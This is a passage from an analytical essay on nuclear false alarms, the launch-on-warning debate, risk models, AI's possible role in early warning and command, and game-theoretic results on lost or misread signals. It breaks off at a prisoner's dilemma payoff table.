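The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning to his superiors as a false alarm. Kania (2018), in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare*, writes that he expected a real American attack to involve a massive salvo, not just a few missiles. She calls his decision a guess and thinks an officer who simply trusted the system might have reported an attack. Soviet ground radars, which could detect a missile only once it had risen above the horizon, later found nothing. Petrov told the BBC in 2013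 that 23 minutes passed before he was sure the alarm was false.

Petrov's reasoning was sensible, but it assumed that an American attack would begin with many missiles. A government that wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before it could give orders might have begun with only a few. Nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, since other officers would still have had to assess it. The Soviet government did not contact Washington and kept the incident secret, so Americans learned about it only in the 1990s.

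### A notice that stopped in Moscow, 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Russian radar crews saw a large rocket climbing from the direction of waters where American submarines might patrol. A single missile from there could have been the start of an attack, exploding at high altitude to blind the radars. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin and activated his portable nuclear command system, according to IPS. Within minutes the crews could see that the rocket was heading away from Russia. It fell into the sea near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch.

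Weeks earlier, Norway's foreign ministry had sent notice of the launch to neighbouring countries, including Russia, as it was supposed to. By most accounts the notice reached the foreign ministry in Moscow, but nobody passed it on to the radar crews. It has never become clear which official failed to forward it.

As with the hotline in 1967, the weak point was passing the message on within the receiving government. Even if Norway had confirmed that Moscow had the notice, it might not have learned that the radar crews did not. Requiring a receipt from the crews' duty desk would have exposed the gap before launch. Moscow could have called Oslo during the flight to identify the rocket, but there is no sign that anyone did.

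It is uncertain how close Yeltsin came to a decision. He disclosed the episode himself the next day, during an unpopular war in Chechnya, and may have been glad to appear vigilant. Activating the command system allowed him to consult his commanders, a step well short of ordering a launch.

### How many warnings were serious

False or puzzling signals were routine, so the number of "false alarms" depends heavily on the definition. In *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* (1978), Brzezinski told Carter that there had been seven false alarms since 1960 and that NORAD had "no" confidence in the warning each time. Hart and Goldwater instead counted the telephone conferences at which officers assessed what the sensors had detected.

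| Type of conference | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conference | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conference on a possible threat to North America | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conference | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conference, including the president | 0 | 0 |

The 3,703 routine conferences dealt with events that were neither threatening nor ambiguous, and some took place only because technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor. The figure is sometimes quoted as if each conference had been a near-war. The 147 possible threats are a better measure of how often officers had a decision to make, and only four events escalated further.

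Two of the four were the alarms of 9 November and 3 June. On 3 October 1979 a radar mistook part of an old rocket that was about to fall out of orbit for a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The Pentagon telephoned Odom at four in the morning, and he said the call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible paths of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon.

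The senators' figure of four threat assessment conferences is probably right. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, lists a fifth, on 6 June, but Brown's memorandum and NORAD's timeline, *3/6 June False Indications*, mention only a missile display conference that day.

### Why an accurate sensor gives mostly false alarms

Even an excellent sensor will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare enough. Suppose that a sensor reports 99.9 per cent of real attacks and gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000. Suppose also that in calm times the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. This starting estimate, made before looking at the sensor, is the *prior*. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that an alarm is real:

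P(attack | alarm) = (0.999 × 0.000001) / (0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.001

Suppose a sensor is right 99.9 per cent of the time and a real attack occurs, on average, once in a million days. Over a million days, the sensor would give about 1,000 false alarms and one real one, so about 999 alarms in 1,000 would be false. Thule's "99.9 per cent" may have been misleading for a similar reason, because a computer can measure how closely a signal resembles a missile without taking into account how unlikely an attack is.

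In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack rises. If leaders think the chance of an attack today is one in 100, the same alarm becomes 91 per cent likely to be real. Slemon's question about Khrushchev lowered the prior probability. Low tension in November 1979 also lowered it and made officers sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

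Leaders may misjudge the prior probability of an attack. Suppose they misread a rival and put the chance of an attack at one in 100 when it is really one in 10,000. They will be 91 per cent sure that an alarm is real when the probability is only 9 per cent. Misperception and false alarms therefore make each other worse, and better sensors only partly solve the problem.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. The American system used satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and radars that tracked the missiles, so a cloud that set off a false alarm in one was unlikely to set off a false alarm in the other. The table gives the chance that an attack is real when one sensor reports it and when two equally good sensors both do. In the last column, the sensors share one-tenth of their false alarms, perhaps because their data pass through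 the same computer.

| Chance of attack that day | One alarm | Two independent alarms | Two alarms, some faults shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 50% | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 99% |

If the sensors are independent, both give a false alarm on the same day about once in 2,700 years, compared with about once in 27 years with the shared fault. If they shared every fault, the second alarm would provide no further evidence.

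In June 1980 one small computer at NORAD sent false data to screens at both Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon, so displays that seemed independent shared a single source of error. The fault happened to give them different numbers, which helped to expose it. If it had shown everyone the same plausible attack, officers would have lacked that clue and had to rely on the sensors alone.

If a second sensor detects no attack, that is also evidence, and in this example it returns the probability of attack to the prior. But the second sensor may need several minutes before it can detect anything, and a real attack might begin by destroying it. A government that plans to launch on warning, before any warhead lands, may therefore think it does not have time to wait for confirmation.

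### How close the alarms came to war

The political scientist Scott Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) that the American alarms were signs of fragile organisations. He sees them as "normal accidents", failures that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually produce, and argues that officials learned too little from them because they blamed a cheap chip or a careless individual. He also thinks the outcome might have been worse if an alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a political crisis.

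According to the records, safety measures helped to cause several of the incidents: a computer test in 1979, a check on the communication lines in June 1980, and then an attempt to find the fault. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer before November 1979, but the request failed for lack of funds. The test centre built after the November alarm cost $16 million. In 1985 the GAO found that false events were still occurring.

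Hart and Goldwater came to the more comforting conclusion that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had correctly judged the faulty data. No American alarm had led to a missile attack conference, so several steps remained before a president could have ordered a launch. Crews started the bombers' engines so that the planes could escape destruction on the ground if the attack was real, and they could switch the engines off if it was not.

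In 1981, GAO wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis", and in 1985 it told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

 

The senators and the auditors were partly judging different dangers. The senators asked whether the faulty data might have led the United States to launch missiles. A crisis could also have begun if Soviet officers had seen American bombers starting their engines and raised their own alert. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a defence official would not rule it out and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Brown's claim that there was "no chance" of an irretrievable act was too strong, because he had control over only the American side.

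In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter examined 67 interstate wars from 1816 to 1980 and found only three that began because one side feared an imminent attack and struck first: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War and the Six-Day War. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *The "Accidental War" Question* (2000), doubts that governments have often stumbled into wars they did not want. Both are good reasons to start with a low estimate of the risk of such wars. But most of the wars Reiter studied began before nuclear missiles existed, when leaders usually had days to think, so they are a weaker guide to decisions made in minutes.

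Five alarms without a war are too few to settle the dispute. If each had carried a one-in-100 chance of war, all five would have ended peacefully about 95 per cent of the time, and even at one in ten they would have done so 59 per cent of the time. Ruling out a risk above one in 100 with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 independent alarms of similar seriousness, all ending peacefully. The 147 possible threats of 1979 and 1980 add little evidence, because officers dismissed nearly all of them before they reached the later safeguards.

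The five are not a random sample either. Writers chose them because they were alarming, which makes warning systems look worse than they were, but Soviet secrecy probably hides other cases. Most of the five happened on days when neither government expected war. The National Security Archive notes that false warnings also occurred during the Cuban missile crisis, some involving NORAD. None led to a launch, but they are too few to show how often officers expecting an attack would reject a convincing false alarm.

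## The debate over launch on warning, 1977 to 2026

A government that plans to launch on warning, firing its nuclear missiles before any enemy warhead lands, may have to act on a false alarm before anyone can disprove it. American officials usually call this "launch under attack". The Joint Chiefs of Staff defined the two terms identically during the Cold War, according to the National Security Archive (2019). Some analysts, however, use "launch under attack" only for a launch ordered after both satellites and radars have reported missiles.

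### How many minutes a leader would have

The table uses the American warning times in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). It assumes a flight time of 30 minutes for a land-based missile from Russia and, for illustration, 12 minutes for a missile from a submarine near the coast. The decision deadline is based on a 1975 RAND estimate that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch.

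| Step | Land-based missile | Submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites detect the launch | By minute 3 | By minute 3 |
| Warning staff judge whether it is real | Minute 6 or 7 | Minute 6 or 7 |
| Senior officers confer and brief the president | About minute 8 | About minute 8 |
| Last moment for the president to decide | About minute 23 | About minute 5 |
| First warheads land | About minute 30 | Minute 12 |

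On these figures, the president has about 15 minutes to respond to land-based missiles. The Union of Concerned Scientists puts the maximum at 12 minutes and thinks the actual time is probably much shorter. Against the submarine missile, the deadline passes before the warning staff finish their work. Pentagon analysts reached a similar conclusion in 1981. They expected only 3.5 minutes between the first submarine missile breaking the surface and attacks on American command and communication systems, and found no combination of equipment and procedures that was fast enough.

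In two American false alarms, staff reportedly took eight minutes to make sense of confusing data, instead of the three or four the timetable allowed, and lost their posts as a result. Crews that know this have a reason to decide sooner.

Experts have also disagreed about how long it takes to carry out the order. Analysts at McDonnell Douglas, an aircraft manufacturer, once allowed 15 minutes to send it and launch the missiles. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought crews needed at most three minutes.

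This sequence has no fixed step for contacting the rival. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) describes a more detailed chain from first sensor report to launch, which also has no such step. A president could still ask for the hotline, but officials would have to write, translate, read and answer the message in the same few minutes. A denial would also be hard to believe, because a government that had just launched a surprise attack would deny it too.

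### Why the United States kept the option

In the 1970s American officials feared that Soviet missiles would soon be accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman missiles, which sat in silos at known locations. If the United States launched them on warning of an attack, the Soviet warheads would hit empty silos. Harold Brown argued in 1970, before he became defense secretary, that this possibility would make an attack on the silos "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. The United States could achieve this without promising to launch, as long as it left Soviet leaders unsure whether it would.

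The Carter administration reviewed launch on warning in 1977 and 1978. Pentagon analysts agreed that a credible ability to launch before incoming missiles struck might strengthen deterrence, but they did not think it could replace missiles that were harder to destroy. They thought a president was capable of deciding in minutes, but that American policy should not force him to. With the support of Defense Secretary Harold Brown, planners nevertheless added the option to the nuclear war plan on 1 October 1979.

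William Odom wanted Brzezinski to ask Brown to withdraw it. He thought the warning systems were not good enough to show that the silos were under attack, and he pointed out that many of the American missiles would be aimed at empty Soviet silos. Both sides could cite the NORAD false alarm a few weeks later, since the warning was wrong but officers recognised the error within minutes.

President Reagan's directive on nuclear planning kept the US position on launch on warning deliberately vague. The United States would not "rely on" it in an "irrevocable manner", but would leave Soviet planners uncertain about the US response. The directive required bombers to be ready to take off on warning because they could turn back.

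Vagueness about whether a government would launch on warning can cause misperception as well as deterrence. At arms control talks in 1970, the chief American negotiator, Gerard Smith, asked whether governments should fire missiles based on data from fallible sensors. The senior Soviet officer present, Nikolai Ogarkov, told an American general that, as a military man, the general should know the answer. Smith conceded that Soviet uncertainty might have some deterrent value, but thought a mistaken Soviet view of American policy would be more dangerous than useful. A government that expects its rival to launch on warning has a reason to shorten its own reaction time.

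The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, considered the option again when the air force was looking for a safe base for the new MX missile. Its report *MX Missile Basing* (1981) judged launch under attack technically feasible if the government substantially improved its warning and communication systems. The president would still have to be in contact with both the sensors and the missile forces at the critical moment, and make an unprecedented decision in a few minutes using only data from remote sensors.

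### The case against it

Blair practised launching on warning about a hundred times as a missile officer between 1972 and 1974, and later became one of its best-informed critics. He and others doubted that a president would be as free to wait as official policy suggested. General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces in the early 1990s, described a system "structured to drive the president invariably toward a decision to launch under attack". Planners had designed it for speed, with checklists and rehearsed procedures, so a president who wanted to wait would have to resist the process during a briefing of about a minute.

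The William J. Perry Project, founded by a former defense secretary, stresses that nobody can recall a missile after launch and argues that keeping missiles ready to fire within minutes weakens the barriers to accidental and unauthorised launches. In October 2010 a control centre in Wyoming lost contact with 50 nuclear missiles for nearly an hour because of a badly installed circuit card. Bruce Blair worried more about the control centres' inability to detect and cancel an unauthorised launch than about whether the missiles could still be fired.

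Critics also argue that deterrence does not require the option to launch on warning. American submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack and could retaliate, as the State Department maintained in 2015. A 2012 Pentagon study concluded that Russia could not gain a significant military advantage from a first strike, mainly because of those submarines. The Union of Concerned Scientists argues that the submarines already deter Russian leaders if they are rational, and that keeping missiles on high alert would not help if they are irrational.

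This argument is strong for the United States, but it depends on submarines remaining hard to find. Shanahan (2025) warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines or mobile missiles reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it can retaliate. The argument is also weaker for a country with fewer submarines at sea, such as Russia, where most high-alert warheads in 2016 were probably on missiles in silos.

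### Lowering alert levels

Governments can make their missiles slower to launch in several ways. Each American silo has a safety switch that prevents ignition while maintenance workers are inside. In 1991 crews used these switches to take 450 missiles off alert within two days, and Blair estimated that enough crews could do this, or reverse it, in about half a day. Storing warheads separately from the missiles or blocking the silo doors would be easier for a rival to verify and slower to undo. In 2012 a commission chaired by General James Cartwright, a former head of US Strategic Command, proposed giving leaders 24 to 72 hours to assess a threat.

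The American government's main objection was that a crisis could start a race to put the missiles back on alert. Each side would fear being second, and the side that finished first might believe it had a brief chance to strike successfully. The Union of Concerned Scientists replies that the race would have no purpose if the United States removed launch on warning from its war plans and relied on submarines to retaliate. This holds only if leaders keep to the new plan under pressure. A switch that crews can reverse in half a day is a weak commitment, and a rival cannot easily check how the switch is set.

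Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, has suggested using that secrecy. Each country would keep its missiles off alert part of the time without revealing when. A potential attacker would have to assume that the missiles were ready, and neither side would see a change that might start a race. Barrett and colleagues like the idea but caution that one country might be the first to learn how to detect the other's alert level, which would make a first strike more tempting. Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington research organisation, suggests that the two camps might agree more easily if they focused on giving leaders more time, by whatever means, and treated alert levels as one part of that problem.

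### Estimating the risk

In peacetime, officers have usually had time to explain a false alarm. In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) asked whether officers would have enough time in a crisis if both superpowers adopted launch on warning. Wallace and his colleagues estimated about a 50 per cent chance that a long crisis would bring a false alarm serious enough to trigger an attack.

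Barrett and colleagues later built a similar comparison into a fault tree, a diagram of the events that must combine to produce a disaster. In their model a mistaken launch requires a false alarm, a decision by officers to take it to the leader, and a decision by the leader to launch. In calm periods the alarm must normally come from two kinds of sensor. In a crisis one is enough if nobody has resolved the alarm before time runs out. The chance of this is

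P(unresolved) = e^(−w/y),

where *w* is the time available for a decision and *y* is the average time needed to resolve an alarm, most likely 3.5 minutes.

For an alarm from a single type of sensor that looks like a land-based attack on the United States, the most likely decision time in the model is about 20 minutes, and the formula gives a 0.3 per cent chance that the alarm will still be unresolved by then. For an apparent submarine attack, the decision time is 3.25 minutes and the chance is 40 per cent. At a rate of 149 alarms a year, a 30-day crisis would bring about 12. If all of them looked like submarine missiles, about five would still be unresolved when the decision time ran out. If all looked like land-based missiles, the chance of even one remaining unresolved would be only about 4 per cent.

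Communication with the rival matters here if it shortens *y*. Cutting the average from 3.5 minutes to 2 would lower the 40 per cent to 20 per cent. A hotline between leaders is probably too slow to do this, but an automatic exchange of launch data might be fast enough.

To calculate the annual risk, the researchers multiplied the rate of each kind of false alarm by the probability of each later step, then added the results. If the total is *x* mistaken launches a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−x). They ran the calculation 10,000 times with different values drawn from ranges like these.

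| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Alarms from one type of sensor | 43 to 255 a year, from American records of 1977–1983 |
| Alarms from two types of sensor | None or two a year, from the same records |
| Serious crisis | Most likely one in 50 years, lasting 13 to 30 days |
| Leader launches on a serious alarm in calm times | One in three on average |
| Leader launches on a serious alarm in a crisis | One in two on average |

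The median estimate was a 0.9 per cent chance of a mistaken launch each year, and the mean was 2 per cent, with a 90 per cent range of 0.02 to 7 per cent. Assuming that leaders would never launch on a false alarm in calm times lowered the median to 0.3 per cent. Moving both countries' missile submarines far from each other's coasts also reduced it from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent, while keeping both forces at lower alert half the time reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The model also included nuclear terrorism that resembled a missile attack, but this added little to the risk.

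The weakest assumption is the chance that a leader would launch. The researchers knew of one relevant case in calm times, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, and none in a crisis. They began by treating every probability from zero to one as equally likely, and that case, which ended peacefully, lowered the average only from one in two to one in three. If the true figure for calm times were one in 100, the risk from false alarms then would be more than thirty times smaller.

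The absence of a mistaken launch does not show which figure is right, because even at a constant risk of 2 per cent a year, the chance of going 37 years without one would be 47 per cent. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for predicting war, because many of the guesses in it affect every remedy similarly. Official analysis may be no better, since RAND researchers found that the United States did not appear to have a consistently used method for assessing the risk.

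### American, Russian and Chinese postures

George W. Bush criticised high alert levels as a presidential candidate, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the basic posture. In 2016 the United States and Russia each had roughly 900 missile warheads ready for launch within minutes. In September 2025 Shanahan still listed launch on warning among the situations an American president might face.

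Russian policy is harder to establish. Blair argued that launch on warning became central to Soviet and then Russian planning as warning systems improved, but Podvig has disputed that the Soviet Union had such a posture. According to the National Security Archive, President Vladimir Putin's remarks in October 2018 strongly suggested a "counter-strike on warning" policy. Russia's published principles of nuclear deterrence, which Putin revised in November 2024, allow Russia to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data on a ballistic missile launch against it. Much like the American policy, they permit a response before impact but do not require one.

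China has moved furthest from its earlier position. In 2016 it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so it could not launch them within minutes. The Pentagon now believes China is developing an "early warning counterstrike", the ability to launch after detecting an attack and before the first warhead explodes. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon estimated that Chinese satellites could detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre in three to four minutes (The Washington Times, 2025). It also stated that China had loaded more than 100 silos with DF-31-class missiles (Erickson, 2025).

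In December 2024 China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, an ability that launch on warning would require. However, a fast launch does not show that Chinese leaders have decided to fire before impact. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* points out that a Chinese policy document mentions improvements in early warning and rapid response but does not confirm the Pentagon's claim. Korda (2026) explains in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that the Pentagon's report was shorter than earlier editions because it concentrated on new information. A missing detail therefore does not mean that the Pentagon has changed its mind.

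If the Pentagon is right, China will be learning to use a new warning system just as it shortens its reaction time. False alarms have been more common in a system's early years, as at Thule in 1960.

### Artificial intelligence in warning and command

In a January 2025 debate described in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that AI software could identify missiles and calculate their paths faster than people can, leaving leaders more of the half hour for judgement.

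Software that assessed a warning instantly would save the three or four minutes that staff now need. That would help a president facing land-based missiles, but in the submarine example it would bring the briefing forward only to about minute 4 or 5, when the deadline is already arriving. Better discrimination between real attacks and false alarms could help more. In the earlier example of a sensor that gives a false alarm on one peaceful day in 1,000, reducing false alarms tenfold would raise the chance that an alarm in calm times was real from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so leaders would still have good reason to doubt it.

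Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that wrote its policy on autonomous weapons, opposed Mineiro in the debate. He argued that software has no set of real nuclear wars to learn from, and that AI tends to fail in situations unlike its training data. A system might perform well for years in peacetime and then fail in its first crisis. By then its operators might have stopped questioning it because of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too much, which time pressure makes worse.

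AI models have become much better at unfamiliar problems since January 2025, so Scharre's general claim that they cannot adapt is now too strong. His point about evidence still holds. Engineers can test a warning system only on the kinds of simulated attack they think of, and a good record on quiet days does not show how the system would perform while both sides were moving forces and jamming radars.

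The software's effect also depends on how engineers install it. A program that combined satellite and radar data into a single confidence score could remove the kind of check that exposed the false alarm of 1979, especially if its operators never saw the separate readings. If officers used the same program as an extra check instead, it might detect a discrepancy they had missed through tiredness. Horowitz and colleagues similarly expect the effect of automation to depend on design, training and operators' habits as well as on the task.

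Shanahan, a retired American air force general, also worries about AI outside the nuclear system. Software that analyses satellite images or summarises intelligence could influence a nuclear decision without the leader knowing that AI was involved. He wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. In September 2025 he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. He also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" under human authority. Those plans may involve only supporting systems of the kind that worry Shanahan.

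Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, thinks that fears of machines deciding to launch distract from more likely dangers. He argues that political leaders would never give up the most important decision of their lives, and cites a study of more than 9,000 Chinese military requests for AI projects, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This may be overstated, given that the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering retaliation. The dangers Singer considers more realistic are AI arms races, miscalculation and weapons that leave less time to decide. He expects AI-guided hypersonic weapons to evade sensors for longer and cut the time for a decision to less than ten minutes, which would leave humans in control of the launch but with less opportunity to use that control well.

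American law protects human control in fairly narrow terms. In Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress states its view that AI could strengthen early warning networks and strategic communications, but that the government must take particular care not to expose critical nuclear systems to compromise. The section then makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it names are the functioning of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons.

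Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the provision, welcomes it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* for keeping human judgement over the use of nuclear weapons while allowing AI in early warning. The wording is narrower than that description, because it requires human action in carrying out a president's decision but does not regulate how the president reaches it. It sets no test for warning software, no minimum time for human review, no duty to tell the president that AI produced an assessment, and no penalty or reporting requirement. Officers could therefore comply fully while carrying out an order that a president gave because of an AI system's false alarm.

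## What game theory found about lost and misread signals, 1975 to 2014

Launch on warning is dangerous largely because it leaves little time to correct a mistake, but more time would not solve every problem. From the 1970s, computer scientists and economists studied what two sides can achieve by exchanging messages that may get lost, and what happens to cooperation when one side misreads the other's actions. They used hypothetical generals and simple games, so their results do not show how often wars start, but they help separate the problems that a better communication channel can solve from those it cannot.

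### The coordinated attack problem

In *Some Constraints and Tradeoffs in the Design of Network Communications* (1975), the computer scientists Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber described two groups of gangsters who had to act together but could communicate only through messengers who might not arrive. Gray's *Notes on data base operating systems* (1978) told the story with generals, and it became known as the *coordinated attack problem*.

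Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. If both attack at the same moment, they win, but a division that attacks alone loses. Neither general will attack unless he is sure the other will too. A messenger needs an hour to cross the valley, and the enemy may capture him.

General A sends the message "attack at dawn". He does not know whether it has arrived, so he waits for an acknowledgement. General B sends one, but now B does not know whether A has received it, and he knows that A will not attack without it. A must therefore acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on. A short proof shows that no number of messages is enough:

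1. If no message arrives, B knows nothing of the plan, so a plan that needs no deliveries cannot work.
2. Imagine that some plan does work, and choose the one that needs the fewest deliveries.
3. Whoever sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived.
4. The plan guarantees that both attack or neither does, so the other general must attack even if the last message is lost.
5. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the plan would work with one delivery fewer. This contradicts step 2.

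The proof applies even when every messenger gets through, because each general has to consider what might have happened to the last one. It also applies to making peace. For example, if North and South are each willing to switch off their automated responses only if the other does so at the same moment, no exchange of messages over an unreliable link can guarantee that they will.

The proof rules out only certainty. Halpern and Moses (1990) point out in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* that it is easy to design a protocol that makes a joint attack very likely. If the enemy captures one messenger in ten, A can send five by separate routes, and the chance that none arrives is one in 100,000. As with warning sensors, this works only if the failures are independent, and an enemy who blocks the whole valley stops all five. Many useful messages do not need joint action.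 When South tells North that it disabled a server by mistake, the explanation can help as soon as North receives and believes it, whether or not South knows that it arrived.

### Common knowledge and uncertain delay

The generals lack *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses illustrate the idea with a puzzle about muddy children. In the simplest case, two children have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both already know. He then asks whether either can prove that their own forehead is muddy, and both answer no. When he asks again, both answer yes, because each has worked out that if their own forehead were clean, the other would have seen no mud and answered yes the first time.

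The children could work this out only because they heard the announcement together and each saw that the other had heard it. Before the announcement, neither knew that the other knew there was mud, and telling each child privately would not have changed that.

Messages between the generals are private, so each one that arrives adds only one level of knowledge. When B receives A's order, he knows the plan. When A receives B's acknowledgement, he knows that B knows, and so on. Halpern and Moses proved that under any correct protocol the generals attack only if the attack is common knowledge between them, and that messages which may fail to arrive cannot create common knowledge.

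Uncertain timing can cause the same problem even when every message arrives. Suppose a message from South to North takes either no time or exactly ten seconds, and both sides know this. South sends a message at noon without writing the time on it.

- South cannot be sure that North has the message until ten seconds after noon.
- North may have received it instantly, so it must wait ten seconds after receipt before it can be sure that South is sure.
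- South must allow for the possibility that North received the message ten seconds late, so it needs until twenty seconds after noon to know that North has reached this point.

Each further level of knowledge takes another ten seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two sides never reach it. If the message always took exactly ten seconds, they would have common knowledge ten seconds after noon. A link with a fixed delay can therefore be better for coordination than one that is faster on average but unpredictable.

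A timestamp solves the problem if both sides share a clock and delivery never takes more than ten seconds. A message stamped "sent at noon" becomes common knowledge at ten seconds past noon, even if it arrived sooner. Real clocks always differ slightly, so strictly speaking no practical system achieves common knowledge this way. Computers still coordinate every day without perfect simultaneity. Halpern and Moses define a weaker state in which everyone learns a fact within a short window, and everyone knows that this is so. This state is enough for actions that can happen slightly apart in time.

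The faster the two sides react, the shorter the window must be. If two systems that react every two seconds stop within a tenth of a second of each other, neither is exposed for long, but if one may stop ten minutes before the other, there is time for the 300 reactions in the earlier example.

### The electronic mail game

The two generals insist on certainty, which real commanders seldom have. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, asked whether players willing to gamble would do better. He found that they might not, even after exchanging very many messages.

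North and South can illustrate his game with simpler payoffs. Both have missile forces on alert after the radar failure. South's investigators will either find that a software error caused the failure or be unable to explain it. If the failure remains unexplained, a side that stands down loses 2 points whatever the other does, and a side that stays on alert loses nothing. If a software error caused it, both would like to stand down, but neither wants to do so alone. The table gives the payoffs in that case, with South's first.

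| | North stands down | North stays on alert |
|---|---|---|
| South stands down | 1, 1 | −2, 0 |
| South stays on alert | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

Only South learns the cause. If it was an error, South's computer automatically notifies North's, and the two computers then automatically acknowledge each other's messages until one is lost. Each message has a chance ε of being lost, here 1 per cent. Officials on each side see only how many messages their own computer has sent. Before the investigation, both sides put the chance of an unexplained failure at 51 per cent and of an error at 49 per cent, the figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof*.

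If the failure is unexplained, South stays on alert. If North receives no message, either there was nothing to report (probability 0.51) or there was an error and the message got lost (probability 0.49 × 0.01). North is therefore 99 per cent sure that the failure is unexplained, and stays on alert too.

Now consider South when it has found an error and sent one message but received no acknowledgement. Either its message got lost, with probability ε, or the message arrived and the acknowledgement got lost, with probability (1 − ε)ε. The chance that South's own message was the one lost is

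ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1 / (2 − ε),

which is always more than one half. With a 1 per cent loss rate it is 50.25 per cent. In that case North has heard nothing and is still on alert. Even if North would certainly stand down in the other case, South can expect at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, from standing down. It stays on alert.

North is in the same position when it has acknowledged South's first message and heard nothing more. Its acknowledgement was probably lost, in which case South, by the previous step, stays on alert. North therefore stays on alert too. The same reasoning applies to each side after every later message. On average the computers send about 100 messages before one gets lost. Both sides know that the failure was an error and would rather stand down together, but neither side ever stands down.

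Refusal spreads this way when the loss from acting alone is larger than (1 − ε) times the gain from acting together. If standing down together were worth 3 points instead of 1, South could expect about 0.49 points from standing down after its first unacknowledged message, so the chain of refusals would stop there.

### How people and protocols escape the result

Rubinstein presented the example as a paradox. Most people who saw on a screen that their computer had sent 17 messages would probably stand down, because they would not work backwards through every step or expect the other side to. Software that calculated the best reply exactly might do worse. According to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*, the conclusion still holds with more realistic message timing and with more players, so the problem does not come only from the artificial way the computers exchange messages.

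A better remedy is to agree in advance which message will be the last. North could stand down when it receives the report of an error and send a single acknowledgement, and South could stand down when the acknowledgement arrives. North faces a 1 per cent chance of standing down alone, so its expected payoff is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2, or 0.97. A fixed deadline has the same effect if both sides agree to stop confirming then and act on what they have received. Both remedies are consistent with the proof about the generals, because whoever sends the last message still takes a small risk. The extra acknowledgements in the original game did harm because the two sides had not agreed which message was the signal to act.

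A third party can also help. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"*, a mediator informs both players in the same way instead of leaving one to inform the other. Suppose the mediator sends each side a separate notice, and each notice has the same independent chance of getting lost. With the payoffs in the table, a side that receives its notice does better by standing down as long as the loss rate is below one in three. At a loss rate of 1 per cent, its expected payoff is again 0.97. The mediator must know the truth and have both sides' trust, and rivals may find this harder to arrange than a reliable cable.

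### How one mistake spoils tit-for-tat

So far both sides have understood every message that arrived. Misread acts cause different problems, which game theorists have mostly studied with the *prisoner's dilemma*. In each round, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. For patrols in the strait, cooperating could mean keeping a safe distance and defecting could mean harassing the other side's ships. The table uses the standard payoffs and lists South's first.

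| | North cooperates | North defects |
|---|---|---|
| South cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| South defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

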